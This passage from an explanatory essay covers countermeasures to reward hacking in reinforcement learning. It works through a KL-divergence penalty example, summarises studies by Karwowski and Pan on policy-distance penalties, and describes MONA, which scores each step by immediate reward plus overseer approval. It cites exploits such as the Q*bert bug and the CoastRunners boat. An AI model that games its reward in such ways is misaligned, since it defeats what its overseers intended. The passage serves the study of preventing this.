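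A made-up example with a single choice shows the effect of weakening the penalty. The trusted policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 attempts. The exploit earns 10 and everything else earns 1. If the penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the most common measure of difference, the best policy's probability for each action is the trusted probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The learner then uses the exploit 89% of the time with a weak penalty (β = 1) and 2% of the time with a stronger one (β = 3). But if the exploit earns 40, the rate at β = 3 is over 99%. The penalty therefore works best against exploits that earn only a little more than the intended behaviour, and it would do little against a bug like the one in Q\*bert, which was worth nearly a million points.

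The penalty discourages a legitimate strategy as much as the exploit if the strategy is equally rare under the trusted policy and earns the same 10 points.

Two results suggest limits to penalising an agent for departing from a given policy. Karwowski and colleagues varied optimisation strength partly by rewarding the agent for acting randomly, which is mathematically a penalty for departing from a random policy. In the runs that went wrong, relaxing the penalty helped at first and then did harm, so an intermediate penalty worked best. Pan and colleagues tested whether harmful policies lie further from a trusted policy than acceptable ones do. Depending on the task and the distance measure, a harmful policy was further away than an acceptable one between 45% and 89% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Each of their three measures fell below 60% on at least one task. They used distance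 to detect harmful policies, not to penalise them, but where distance performs no better than chance, a penalty based on it would restrain good and bad policies alike.

### Approval in place of later outcomes

A third proposal changes how far ahead the learner looks. Karwowski and colleagues found that the harm from optimising a proxy was less severe in short-sighted agents. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, presents a method that trains an agent with no foresight of its own, as Dorigo and Colombetti did in 1994, and has an overseer supply the foresight. The score for each step is

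immediate reward + approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. What actually happens later has no effect on the score for that step.

The CoastRunners boat earned nothing for turning into the lagoon until it reached the targets. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the turn with the reward from those targets. MONA credits the turn only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who wants the boat to finish the race would not approve. Under MONA, the eventual reward from an exploit that takes many steps to prepare therefore does not reinforce those steps.

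Exploits that work in a single step, such as the vacuum cleaner driving backwards, remain unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the immediate reward. *MONA* presents this as a worthwhile tradeoff because these exploits are easier to address.

The approval is itself a shaping reward. Like the immediate scores of 1994, it gives the agent no reason to learn a strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee. An overseer who shared the Go experts' judgement might have marked down AlphaGo's 37th move.
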